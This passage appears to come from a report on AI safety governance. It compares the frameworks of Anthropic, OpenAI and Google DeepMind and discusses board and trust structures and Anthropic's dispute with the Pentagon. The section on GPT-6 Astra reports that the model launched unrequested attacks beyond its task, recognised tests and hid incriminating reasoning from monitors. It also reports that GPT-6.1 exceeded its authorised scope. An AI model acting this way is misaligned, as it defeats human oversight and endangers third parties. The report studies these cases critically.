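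This clause covers development as well as release, and it makes no exception for a company whose rivals continue. However, each signatory sets its own thresholds, with advice from its home government only "as appropriate", and judges for itself whether a model has crossed them. Signatories may also change their approach if they publicly explain why, so a company can move a threshold it finds inconvenient and still claim to have kept its word. There is no penalty for breaking the agreement.

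### Three frameworks compared

OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. The table compares the July 2026 edition of Anthropic's framework with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025. For OpenAI, it also includes practices from the company's post of 18 November 2026, *Managing frontier AI risk*.

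| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated AI research | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or automation doubles the pace of AI progress | "High": as useful as a mid-career engineer assisting every researcher. "Critical": fully automated research, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the 2024 time | Models substantially speed up AI progress, or could fully automate a research team's work at similar cost |
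| Loss of control | Models have enough access, autonomy and skill at subterfuge that they could plausibly commit sabotage leading to a later catastrophe | No separate threshold. Research continues on autonomy and on models that undermine safeguards | Exploratory levels for models that could reason their way around human control |
| Who decides | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | Management, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group, with oversight by a board committee | Internal governance bodies |
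| Internal use | Covered in published risk reports if a model poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones | Safety review before employees use a model for practical work | Safety case before large-scale internal use of models that reach the AI research thresholds |

All three companies watch for automated research because it could quickly bring every other danger closer. They have found it hard to say when it begins. In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) set the threshold at a model that could produce, in one year, two years of AI progress at the average pace of 2018 to 2024. Anthropic revised that definition in April and again in July.

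Under the July wording, one way to cross the threshold is for the overall pace of progress to double. This is demanding because gains multiply. If models normally improve ninefold in a year, two years of gains in one year means an 81-fold improvement. Anthropic specified that the threshold is not crossed if AI tools dramatically speed up research but other factors slow it down, so that overall progress stays steady. It argues that such a trend would probably continue rather than accelerate, and that the threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration.

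This argument is reasonable, but a company could come to depend heavily on AI for its research without crossing the threshold. It is also hard for an outsider to tell whether a company changed a definition because it was bad or to keep its next model under the threshold.

A model can do harm during internal use, before its release, as OpenAI's did in July. OpenAI now monitors all internal deployments in which models use tools. Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed in public. The public may therefore learn of the risk only after Anthropic's employees have begun to use the model.

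At all three companies, management makes the initial decision. Anthropic's board and a separate trust must approve a risk report only when the company's argument for going ahead relies heavily on the risks rivals already pose. OpenAI says that the advisory group "may" review its decisions but does not specify when it must do so.

OpenAI's arrangements are also changing. The *Financial Times* reported that in July 2026 the company disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. In August, the company also announced that it was rewriting its safety framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

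### What Anthropic removed from its pledge

Anthropic used to make the firmest promise of the three. It said in its original framework, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fell behind. The May 2025 edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The company did not make this commitment conditional on what its competitors did.

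Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, ended that. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, call it the most significant update so far. Anthropic now lists separately what it plans to do whatever happens and what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says of the industry measures that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It commits itself to a delay in only two situations, both of which involve a model that has crossed the automated research threshold:

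- Anthropic has such a model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

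These conditions will rarely hold. Leading American companies are often only a few months apart, as Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei has said, so there will seldom be clear evidence of a safe lead. One careless competitor would rule out the second situation. A model that could help experts design a new pathogen, but could not automate AI research, would trigger neither. Anthropic does promise strong protections against that danger whatever its rivals do, and it says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too.

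Anthropic's main reason is that risk depends on the whole industry. If one careful company stops and others carry on, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful company loses the means to do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic also says that its tests cannot show convincingly that a threshold has been crossed, that American politics has turned against regulation, and that no company can achieve the strongest safeguards alone. It cites a report by the research organisation RAND that found security able to stop the most capable states from stealing weights is "currently not possible". In a statement to Business Insider, quoted in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, the company also mentioned "heightened competition".

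The argument about rivals would be strong if a pause by one company neither slowed the others nor persuaded them to follow. OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their work later in 2026, but those pauses were too short or too recent to show whether that happens. The argument also depends on Anthropic being more careful than whichever company would replace it as a leader in AI, and every company believes it is more careful than its rivals.

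Critics object mainly that Anthropic had let people rely on the pledge. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay written in a personal capacity to defend the change, points out that the company could always revise its policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The writer concedes that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was binding itself to pause. A critic who replied to the essay on the forum LessWrong quoted that concession and wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding and that he should hold the company to it.

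The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and some conclude that such commitments are worthless. Anthropic's defenders are right about the text of the commitments, but a promise helps outsiders only if they can predict that the company will keep it when doing so goes against its interests. Anthropic dropped its promise to stop before it had ever had to stop.

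Anthropic offers more information in place of the pledge. It publishes a risk report every three to six months, and must seek outside review if a report covers a model past the automated research threshold and has significant redactions. It also sets public goals and grades itself on them. One goal was to build an automated system that finds ways around its biological weapons classifiers at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early. Such goals are easier to check than a vague promise of safety, but Anthropic does not describe them as hard commitments.

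Anthropic has still held models back since then. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, criticised version 3 in October for dropping the commitment to slow or stop unilaterally. Amodei replied, in a message that Mowshowitz reprinted, that Anthropic had its Mythos class of models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, once it had better safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. He estimated that the company lost much of a several-month lead by waiting.

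On 30 November Anthropic went further and paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It also put off training its next model from November to January. Amodei said that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the delay, Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Anthropic could therefore still stop after dropping the pledge, but management would choose when, and could choose differently next year.

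### OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra and withholds GPT-6.1

OpenAI faced the same choice twice in September 2026. GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach "Critical", the highest level in its framework, for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, defines a model as Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a broad goal.

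Astra scored 100 per cent on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious browser flaws made public more recently. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, the model broke out of a browser's protected area and ran commands on the computer itself.

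Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI must halt development of a model rated Critical until it has specified adequate safeguards. It had warned in August that Astra might qualify, and it delayed parts of the model's training and release while it strengthened protections. It announced the Critical rating on the same day as its judgement that the safeguards were sufficient, so it never had to stop work on a model it had formally rated Critical.

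The release began two days later. The Next Web (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations received access first, and that paying ChatGPT users would follow within days. OpenAI limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first, with approved users who defend computer systems to come next. It also runs classifiers that check the model's reasoning and actions and can stop it mid-task.

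OpenAI has to guard against both attackers misusing the model and the model attacking on its own. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of disallowed requests in tests designed to trick it, up from 59 per cent for Sol. About one attempt in twelve still got past the model's own refusals, so preventing misuse depends heavily on the other layers of protection.

The evidence on Astra's own conduct is mixed. OpenAI gave Astra and Sol extremely hard hacking tasks, with a tempting way to cheat by breaking into surrounding systems. With production safeguards off, Sol tried to do so in 56 per cent of tests and Astra in none. But Astra did worse than Sol in simulations run by Britain's AI Security Institute. With OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, a pre-release version of Astra carried out an attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside its task, in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per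 cent for Sol.

Astra behaved better than its predecessor in one set of tests and much worse in another. This may be because it recognised OpenAI's test as a test. Transformer, a publication about AI, noted that OpenAI's safety report describes the model as unusually aware of being evaluated, much harder to monitor than earlier models, and able to manipulate its visible reasoning to hide incriminating information. Neither experiment tested the product as sold, with every safeguard on. But a company that relies on safeguards to contain a model needs them most when the model's good behaviour in tests is in doubt.

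OpenAI made the opposite decision about the next version. The *Wall Street Journal* reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests of deception and of whether the model stayed within its authorised scope. According to Reuters' account of the report, it did not reliably stay within that scope. In a post on 18 November, OpenAI still cited GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it was holding back. It said it had introduced safety cases and now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

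Most thresholds in safety frameworks concern a model's capabilities, but OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 because of how the model tended to behave, and no published capability threshold appears to have forced the decision. This is some evidence that a company will give up a launch for safety even when no rule requires it. However, OpenAI made the decision after a summer of break-ins, when another incident would have badly damaged the company.

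### How well companies keep their promises

Four developers agreed at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 to open their models to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not given Britain's AI Safety Institute the agreed access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani, 2025) is the most systematic check of those commitments. It grades all sixteen companies on their public disclosures, using a detailed scoring scheme based on the eight commitments. The average score was 52 per cent, and OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and eleven companies scored zero.

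A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public evidence of the protection they were looking for. The company may still protect its weights, and it may have good reasons to keep its security measures secret. The scores show how far outsiders can confirm that companies keep their promises, which they can hardly do for weight security.

For the December 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index*, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on 35 indicators in six areas from public material and a questionnaire to companies. Eight independent experts then graded eight companies. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five grades in the D range. No company received higher than a D for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI at least as capable as people.

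The institute organised the pause letter and the call to prohibit superintelligence, so it is not neutral, although it left the grading to outside experts. Those experts judged companies by what they thought a company ought to do, whereas Wang and colleagues checked them against the companies' own promises. Both assessments also predate Anthropic's change of policy and the two Astra decisions. Neither can show whether a company would stop when it mattered, because in 2025 hardly any had faced that choice in public.

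### Which promises have become law

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which announced Anthropic's November pause, says the danger of losing control depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back. Laws in several places now require developers to publish a safety framework, but seldom require them to stop.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report serious safety incidents, usually within 15 days, and send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A developer may weaken its framework if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days, so the law would not have prevented a change like Anthropic's.

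A company can also choose which document the law applies to. Anthropic meets the state's requirements through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which Calvin complains is weaker than its main policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, and contains no binding rules on internal use. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei defended the separate document by saying the company needed flexibility. California can therefore enforce the compliance framework, but not necessarily the main policy.

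New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report serious incidents within 72 hours. The legislature's original bill would have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which would have turned part of the Seoul promise into law. The governor negotiated amendments that removed the prohibition.

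Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* lists Illinois's SB 315 with the California and New York laws as transparency legislation that Anthropic helped to pass. He also argues that transparency is no longer enough, and that government should be able to block a model after outside tests, much as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft.

The European Union comes closest to a legal duty to stop. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Developers can show that they comply by following the EU's Code of Practice. Its signatories must consider systemic risks, including loss of control, and agree to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if they judge those risks acceptable. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but the Act's duties apply to every company that offers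 such models in the EU.

Developers in Europe still set their own criteria for acceptable risk, as they did in Seoul, but a regulator can now challenge those criteria. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to order it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

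## Who inside a company can overrule its management

Safety frameworks mostly let the managers who want to sell a model decide whether to hold it back. A director, trustee or employee who thinks a launch is too dangerous needs some power over those managers to stop it. OpenAI's founders gave that power to a nonprofit board, which used it in November 2023 to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman.

### OpenAI's purpose and its Charter

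Sam Altman, Elon Musk and a group of researchers founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015, a year after Musk and Hawking gave their warnings. They wanted a leading laboratory that would put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests once human-level AI came within reach. They announced that OpenAI would work for humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return".

In 2018 OpenAI published a Charter promising that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI feared that a race in the last stages of development would leave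 no time for safety precautions.

OpenAI judges whether a rival is safety-conscious and how close it is, so nobody outside the company can invoke the clause. Anthropic looks like the obvious candidate because its founders left OpenAI over safety, but the two companies now compete fiercely for the same customers. In April 2026 OpenAI issued new principles that omit the promise (Euronews, 2026), though the Charter stayed on its website.

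OpenAI needed far more money than donors would give, so in 2019 it set up a for-profit arm that could take investment. It capped investors' returns, and the first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in. In its essay *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI presented the cap and the Charter clause as safeguards against the temptation to release something catastrophically dangerous. The company has since abolished the cap.

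The nonprofit's board controlled the for-profit arm and could dismiss its chief executive. The directors' duty was to the mission, and the investors, including Microsoft, had no vote.

### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

On Friday 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Altman. They said he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and gave no details. The four were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three outsiders, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. They also removed Greg Brockman, the company's president, as chairman of the board, and he resigned that day. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, heard the news only minutes before the public.

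Investors pressed for Altman's return over the weekend, but on Sunday night the board appointed its second interim chief executive in three days. Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. By Monday evening more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, had signed a letter threatening to join Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Many employees also had money at stake, because the crisis endangered a planned sale of their shares that valued the company at about $86 billion.

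The directors proposed a merger with Anthropic, but Dario Amodei rejected it, according to Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025). Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo kept his seat.

A law firm that the new board hired to review the affair reported in March 2024 that the old board had acted within its authority, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It also found that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not prompted the decision. Toner gave a different account that May, saying that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes and that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. In either version, the board was not trying to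 stop a particular dangerous model, so the episode is only indirect evidence of whether a board could.

Nobody disputed that OpenAI's board had the formal power to dismiss Sam Altman, yet its decision lasted only five days. Most of the company's value lay in its staff and in computing power that Microsoft supplied, and the board controlled neither. According to a letter from employees, the board had told executives that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". But destroying the company would not have stopped the work, because the same people would have continued it at Microsoft, where no nonprofit board had any say.

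### The structure since October 2025

The crisis prompted OpenAI to try to restructure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. The company's first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, could challenge this plan because they supervise charities. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Under pressure from both attorneys general, OpenAI kept the nonprofit in charge.

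The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a legal duty to pursue a stated public purpose alongside profit. The foundation owns about 26 per cent of the company and Microsoft 27 per cent, as The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* reports. Investors and employees own the rest. The foundation's control comes from a special class of shares, and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out what goes with it:

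- The foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission and must ignore the financial interests of stockholders.
- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can demand safety measures, up to halting a release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair may attend all meetings of the company's board but may not be a member of it. The first chair is Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University.
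- The attorney general receives at least 21 days' notice before the foundation agrees to a change of control, a change of mission or a loss of its special rights.

This is a real improvement on the arrangement of 2023, when the board's main means of control was to dismiss the chief executive. The committee can now hold back one model without dismissing anyone. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that had fought the restructuring, welcomed the rule about the mission, calling it "a critical foundational requirement".

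The conditions still leave gaps. Notice gives the attorney general time to object or go to court, but not a veto. The foundation's board can give up its special shares. Only two of the foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, have to stay off the company's board, so the people who supervise the company may largely be the same people who sit on its board. California addresses this overlap by requiring annual training on where the directors' duties lie.

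The duty to consider only the mission also leaves directors more discretion than it appears to. The mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the company eventually removed the word "safely", and *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) traces the change to the 2024 version, which does not mention safety. Delaware reads the mission as including safe development, but a director who wanted to release a risky model could still argue, without citing profit, that a delay would deny patients new medicines or let a more careless rival get ahead.

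Robert Weissman, of the consumer group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the foundation's control of OpenAI "is illusory", because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit did try once, in 2023, but the result supports his conclusion. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* similarly argues that the foundation formally controls OpenAI, but that in practice OpenAI is a profit-seeking enterprise with a charitable shareholder.

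### Musk's lawsuit

Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and sued in 2024, when he was running a rival company. He alleged that Altman and OpenAI had broken a commitment to keep the laboratory a nonprofit. He asked the court to unwind the for-profit company and to send $150 billion in damages to a charitable trust, Fortune (2026) reported. He also wanted Altman and Brockman removed from their posts. OpenAI replied that nobody had made such a promise and that Musk had given his money without conditions.

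The trial in Oakland, California, lasted three weeks. On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, a nine-person jury found that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk said he would appeal.

The verdict decided only that Musk had sued too late, leaving open whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose and whether a donor can challenge a nonprofit laboratory's move towards profit at all. For now, that leaves the two attorneys general as the outsiders best placed to hold OpenAI to its mission. A victory for Musk might have weakened their position because, as The Next Web pointed out, a ruling that undid the restructuring would have put California's safety conditions in doubt.

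The trial also reopened the question of why the old board removed Altman. Several witnesses described him as untruthful, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Jury Hands Victory to Sam Altman and OpenAI*. The directors had made a similar complaint in 2023 but gave the public no evidence for it. The jury did not decide whether it was true.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

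Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI, and they chose a different structure for their own company. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and an outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, chooses most of its directors. The trustees have no financial stake in the company. Under the design Anthropic published in 2023, they pick their own successors, and a large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

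The company described the current version when it applied to sell shares to the public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, divides the stock into five classes:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, up to 49.9% of the total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Google and Amazon | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |
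| F | A company owned by seven co-founders | 50.1% of the total on general matters | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | None |

The Trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. It would have to remove directors, appoint others and rely on them to act. Anthropic's trustees would also have to work through the board to stop a dangerous release, whereas OpenAI's safety committee can halt one by itself. Anthropic's directors also have to balance the public benefit against stockholders' financial interests, which OpenAI's directors must ignore on questions of safety.

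Anthropic's trustees, however, are more clearly separate from management than most of OpenAI's foundation directors. Four of the five seats were filled in October. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the holders: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. All four have run or advised large institutions, but none made a career in AI safety. Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the Trust looks like a good governance body and not an AI safety body.

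The seven co-founders hold the other half of the power through a single Class F share, which decides general stockholder votes and elects the directors whom the Trust does not choose. Any four of them can direct it, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. If they cannot reach a majority, the share's votes split the same way the public's do. The share disappears if the founders' company has fewer than three of the seven left in it for 90 days.

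Mowshowitz reports that public investors cannot change the Trust, but founders and employees together can overrule it. The co-founders include the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the president, Daniela Amodei, who also chairs the board. So the managers the Trust is supposed to check belong to the group that can override it, if enough employees agree. Anthropic's staff would have formal votes, whereas OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign to overturn a board decision in 2023.

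This is less worrying than it sounds, partly because an employee's Class E votes depend almost entirely on how many shares he or she has pledged to charity, so those who have pledged the most have the most say. The co-founders have also pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity. Still, Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* calculates that each kept a stake worth more than $18 billion at the top of the initial price range, and a fifth of that is more than $3.6 billion.

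Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that it might make decisions against their financial interests, but they bought shares anyway. The offering closed on 20 November (Anthropic, 2026). Together with a private sale of shares, it raised more than $107 billion at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Ten days after the offering closed, Anthropic made such a decision when it paused new releases. Stockholders who disliked the pause could not vote it down. However, the chief executive wanted the pause, so it does not show what the Trust could do against his wishes.

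At the other companies, no separate body holds comparable power. Google DeepMind is part of Google, whose two founders hold a majority of the votes at its parent company, Alphabet. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta. Musk's xAI now belongs to SpaceX, whose stock market listing this year concentrated power in Musk's hands (The Straits Times, *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*).

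### Employees as a check

The staff who brought Altman back had shown how much power employees have when nearly all of them agree, but far fewer were worried about safety in 2024. That May, Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI. They had led its "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling AI much smarter than people. The company had promised the team a fifth of its computing power. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team, and Leike joined Anthropic.

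Others who left were less free to speak, because OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on AI governance, refused even though the shares made up most of his family's wealth at the time. After the news site Vox reported on the agreements in May 2024, OpenAI dropped them and released former staff from their promises.

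On 4 June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the thirteen had worked at OpenAI or still did. They argued that ordinary protections for whistleblowers cover illegal acts, while much of what worried them broke no law. They asked companies to accept four principles:

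1. Companies would not ban or punish criticism about risk.
2. Staff could raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert body.
3. Companies would support open criticism, as long as it protected trade secrets.
4. Companies would not retaliate against employees who went public after other channels had failed.

All four of the letter's signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names, which illustrates the problem the letter described. Hinton, Bengio and Russell endorsed it.

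California has since turned part of the four requests into law. Under SB 53, large developers must give staff an anonymous way to report dangers internally, and may not punish employees responsible for assessing serious risks who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities. The law does not include the most contentious request, protection for employees who go to a newspaper. Companies have a fair objection to that protection, since a frightened employee can be mistaken, and confidential details about a model's dangerous abilities could help an attacker.

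Employees often know about a problem long before a director does. But a researcher who resigns in protest can no longer see what the company is doing, and leaves behind colleagues who are on average less worried. Resignations are therefore better at alerting outsiders than at changing what the company does next.

### Whether such a structure can stop a profitable company

Defenders of these structures can argue that the 2023 board failed because it acted badly. It gave one vague sentence as its reason, had no lasting successor ready and surprised its most important partner. Directors who published evidence that a particular model was dangerous might have kept much of the staff on their side. They would also be asking less of employees, who may well accept a three-month launch delay even if they would resign over the loss of a popular chief executive. The law now also backs OpenAI's directors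 if a stockholder sues over a costly delay, because the company's charter forbids them to consider his losses.

The first argument against these checks is that directors and trustees work part-time and learn most of what they know about a model from the managers they supervise. A committee can halt a release only if somebody tells it about a concern in time. Kolter's right to attend the company's board meetings helps, but the board may not know about the concern either.

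Money is the other difficulty. OpenAI's value had risen from about $86 billion at the time of the crisis to $852 billion by the trial in May 2026, so employees and investors now stand to lose roughly ten times as much if a board damages the company. A public listing would add many more people with something to lose. (OpenAI had planned one for late 2026, but Altman said the company had delayed it to deal with safety concerns, Business Today reports.)

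The evidence so far better supports the critics when management wants to press ahead, and the defenders when it wants to stop. Anthropic's share structure protected its November pause from investors who might have preferred sales. But managers announced every pause in 2026, and neither company has said that a board or trust forced one. The clearest test would be if OpenAI's committee halted a model that Altman wanted to release. Even then, the committee's most drastic named power is over releases, so it would come too late to prevent harm during internal testing.

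## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over autonomous weapons

Large customers, like investors and employees, can press a company to give up a safety promise, and a government has legal powers that no other customer has. On 24 February 2026, the day Anthropic's new framework dropped its pledge to stop, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to remove two limits on how the military could use its AI model, Claude. Anthropic refused, and the government tried to shut it out of all federal work.

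### What the Pentagon asked for and what Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, cleared Anthropic for top secret work after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic let the military use Claude for some purposes forbidden to ordinary customers, such as offensive cyber operations. But its terms always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

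In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department wanted a contract that let it and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses", without Anthropic's restrictions. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put such a clause in every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

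At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He also said that the department had other suppliers, who would never hold a veto over it. He said that if Anthropic did not accept the clause by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. Alternatively, he might treat Claude as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply it without the restrictions.

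Dario Amodei refused on 26 February, writing that the company "cannot in good conscience accede". In the *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he gave a different reason for each limit. He called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values and argued that the law had not kept pace with AI. Agencies can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine those scattered records into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

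He objected to fully autonomous weapons because he thought today's models were not reliable enough. He supported partly autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine, and thought fully autonomous ones "may prove critical for our national defense". He had offered to help the department make them more reliable, but it had not accepted. His objection to these weapons could therefore disappear as models improve, but his objection to surveillance would remain even if Claude never made a mistake.

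### Three degrees of human control over a weapon

Amodei defined fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and automate both selecting and engaging targets. Suppose an army wants to use armed drones to stop enemy tanks from reaching a bridge. It could keep people in control in three ways:

- **A person selects each target.** An operator sees a tank on her screen and orders a drone to hit it. She is in the loop.
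- **A person supervises.** The drones find and attack tanks by themselves, while the operator watches and can call off an attack. She is on the loop.
- **A person only sets the rules.** A commander tells the drones to destroy any tank within five kilometres of the bridge before dusk. After that, nobody watches the individual attacks.

If a tank crew tries to surrender, the first operator can choose to spare them, while the second can do so only if she notices in time. Under the third arrangement, the crew's survival depends on whether the drones can recognise a surrender and whether the commander's rules allow for one.

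Even a person who makes the final decision may mostly be trusting the machine. In March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing its two crew. The system had wrongly identified the jet as an incoming missile, and the soldiers operating it accepted that identification, although they could have held their fire.

The January 2023 edition of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on such weapons, requires designers to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require any one of the arrangements above, and the appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation. A commander who decides where, when and against what kind of target to release the drones could meet that standard without seeing any of the tanks.

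The directive requires realistic testing. Senior officials must also approve most weapons that choose their own targets, once before development and again before troops receive them. Supervised systems that defend bases or ships against sudden attack are exempt from this review, and the deputy secretary can waive it when the military need is urgent. The directive is department policy, not law, so the department can rewrite it without asking Congress.

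Allowing "all lawful uses" would therefore have let the military put Claude in a weapon that nobody supervises, once officials had approved it. Anthropic's limit clearly ruled that out, but Amodei's definition is less clear about weapons that a human does supervise. A supervisor with two seconds to react is technically still on the loop, but in practice her weapon differs little from an unsupervised one.

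### Who should decide

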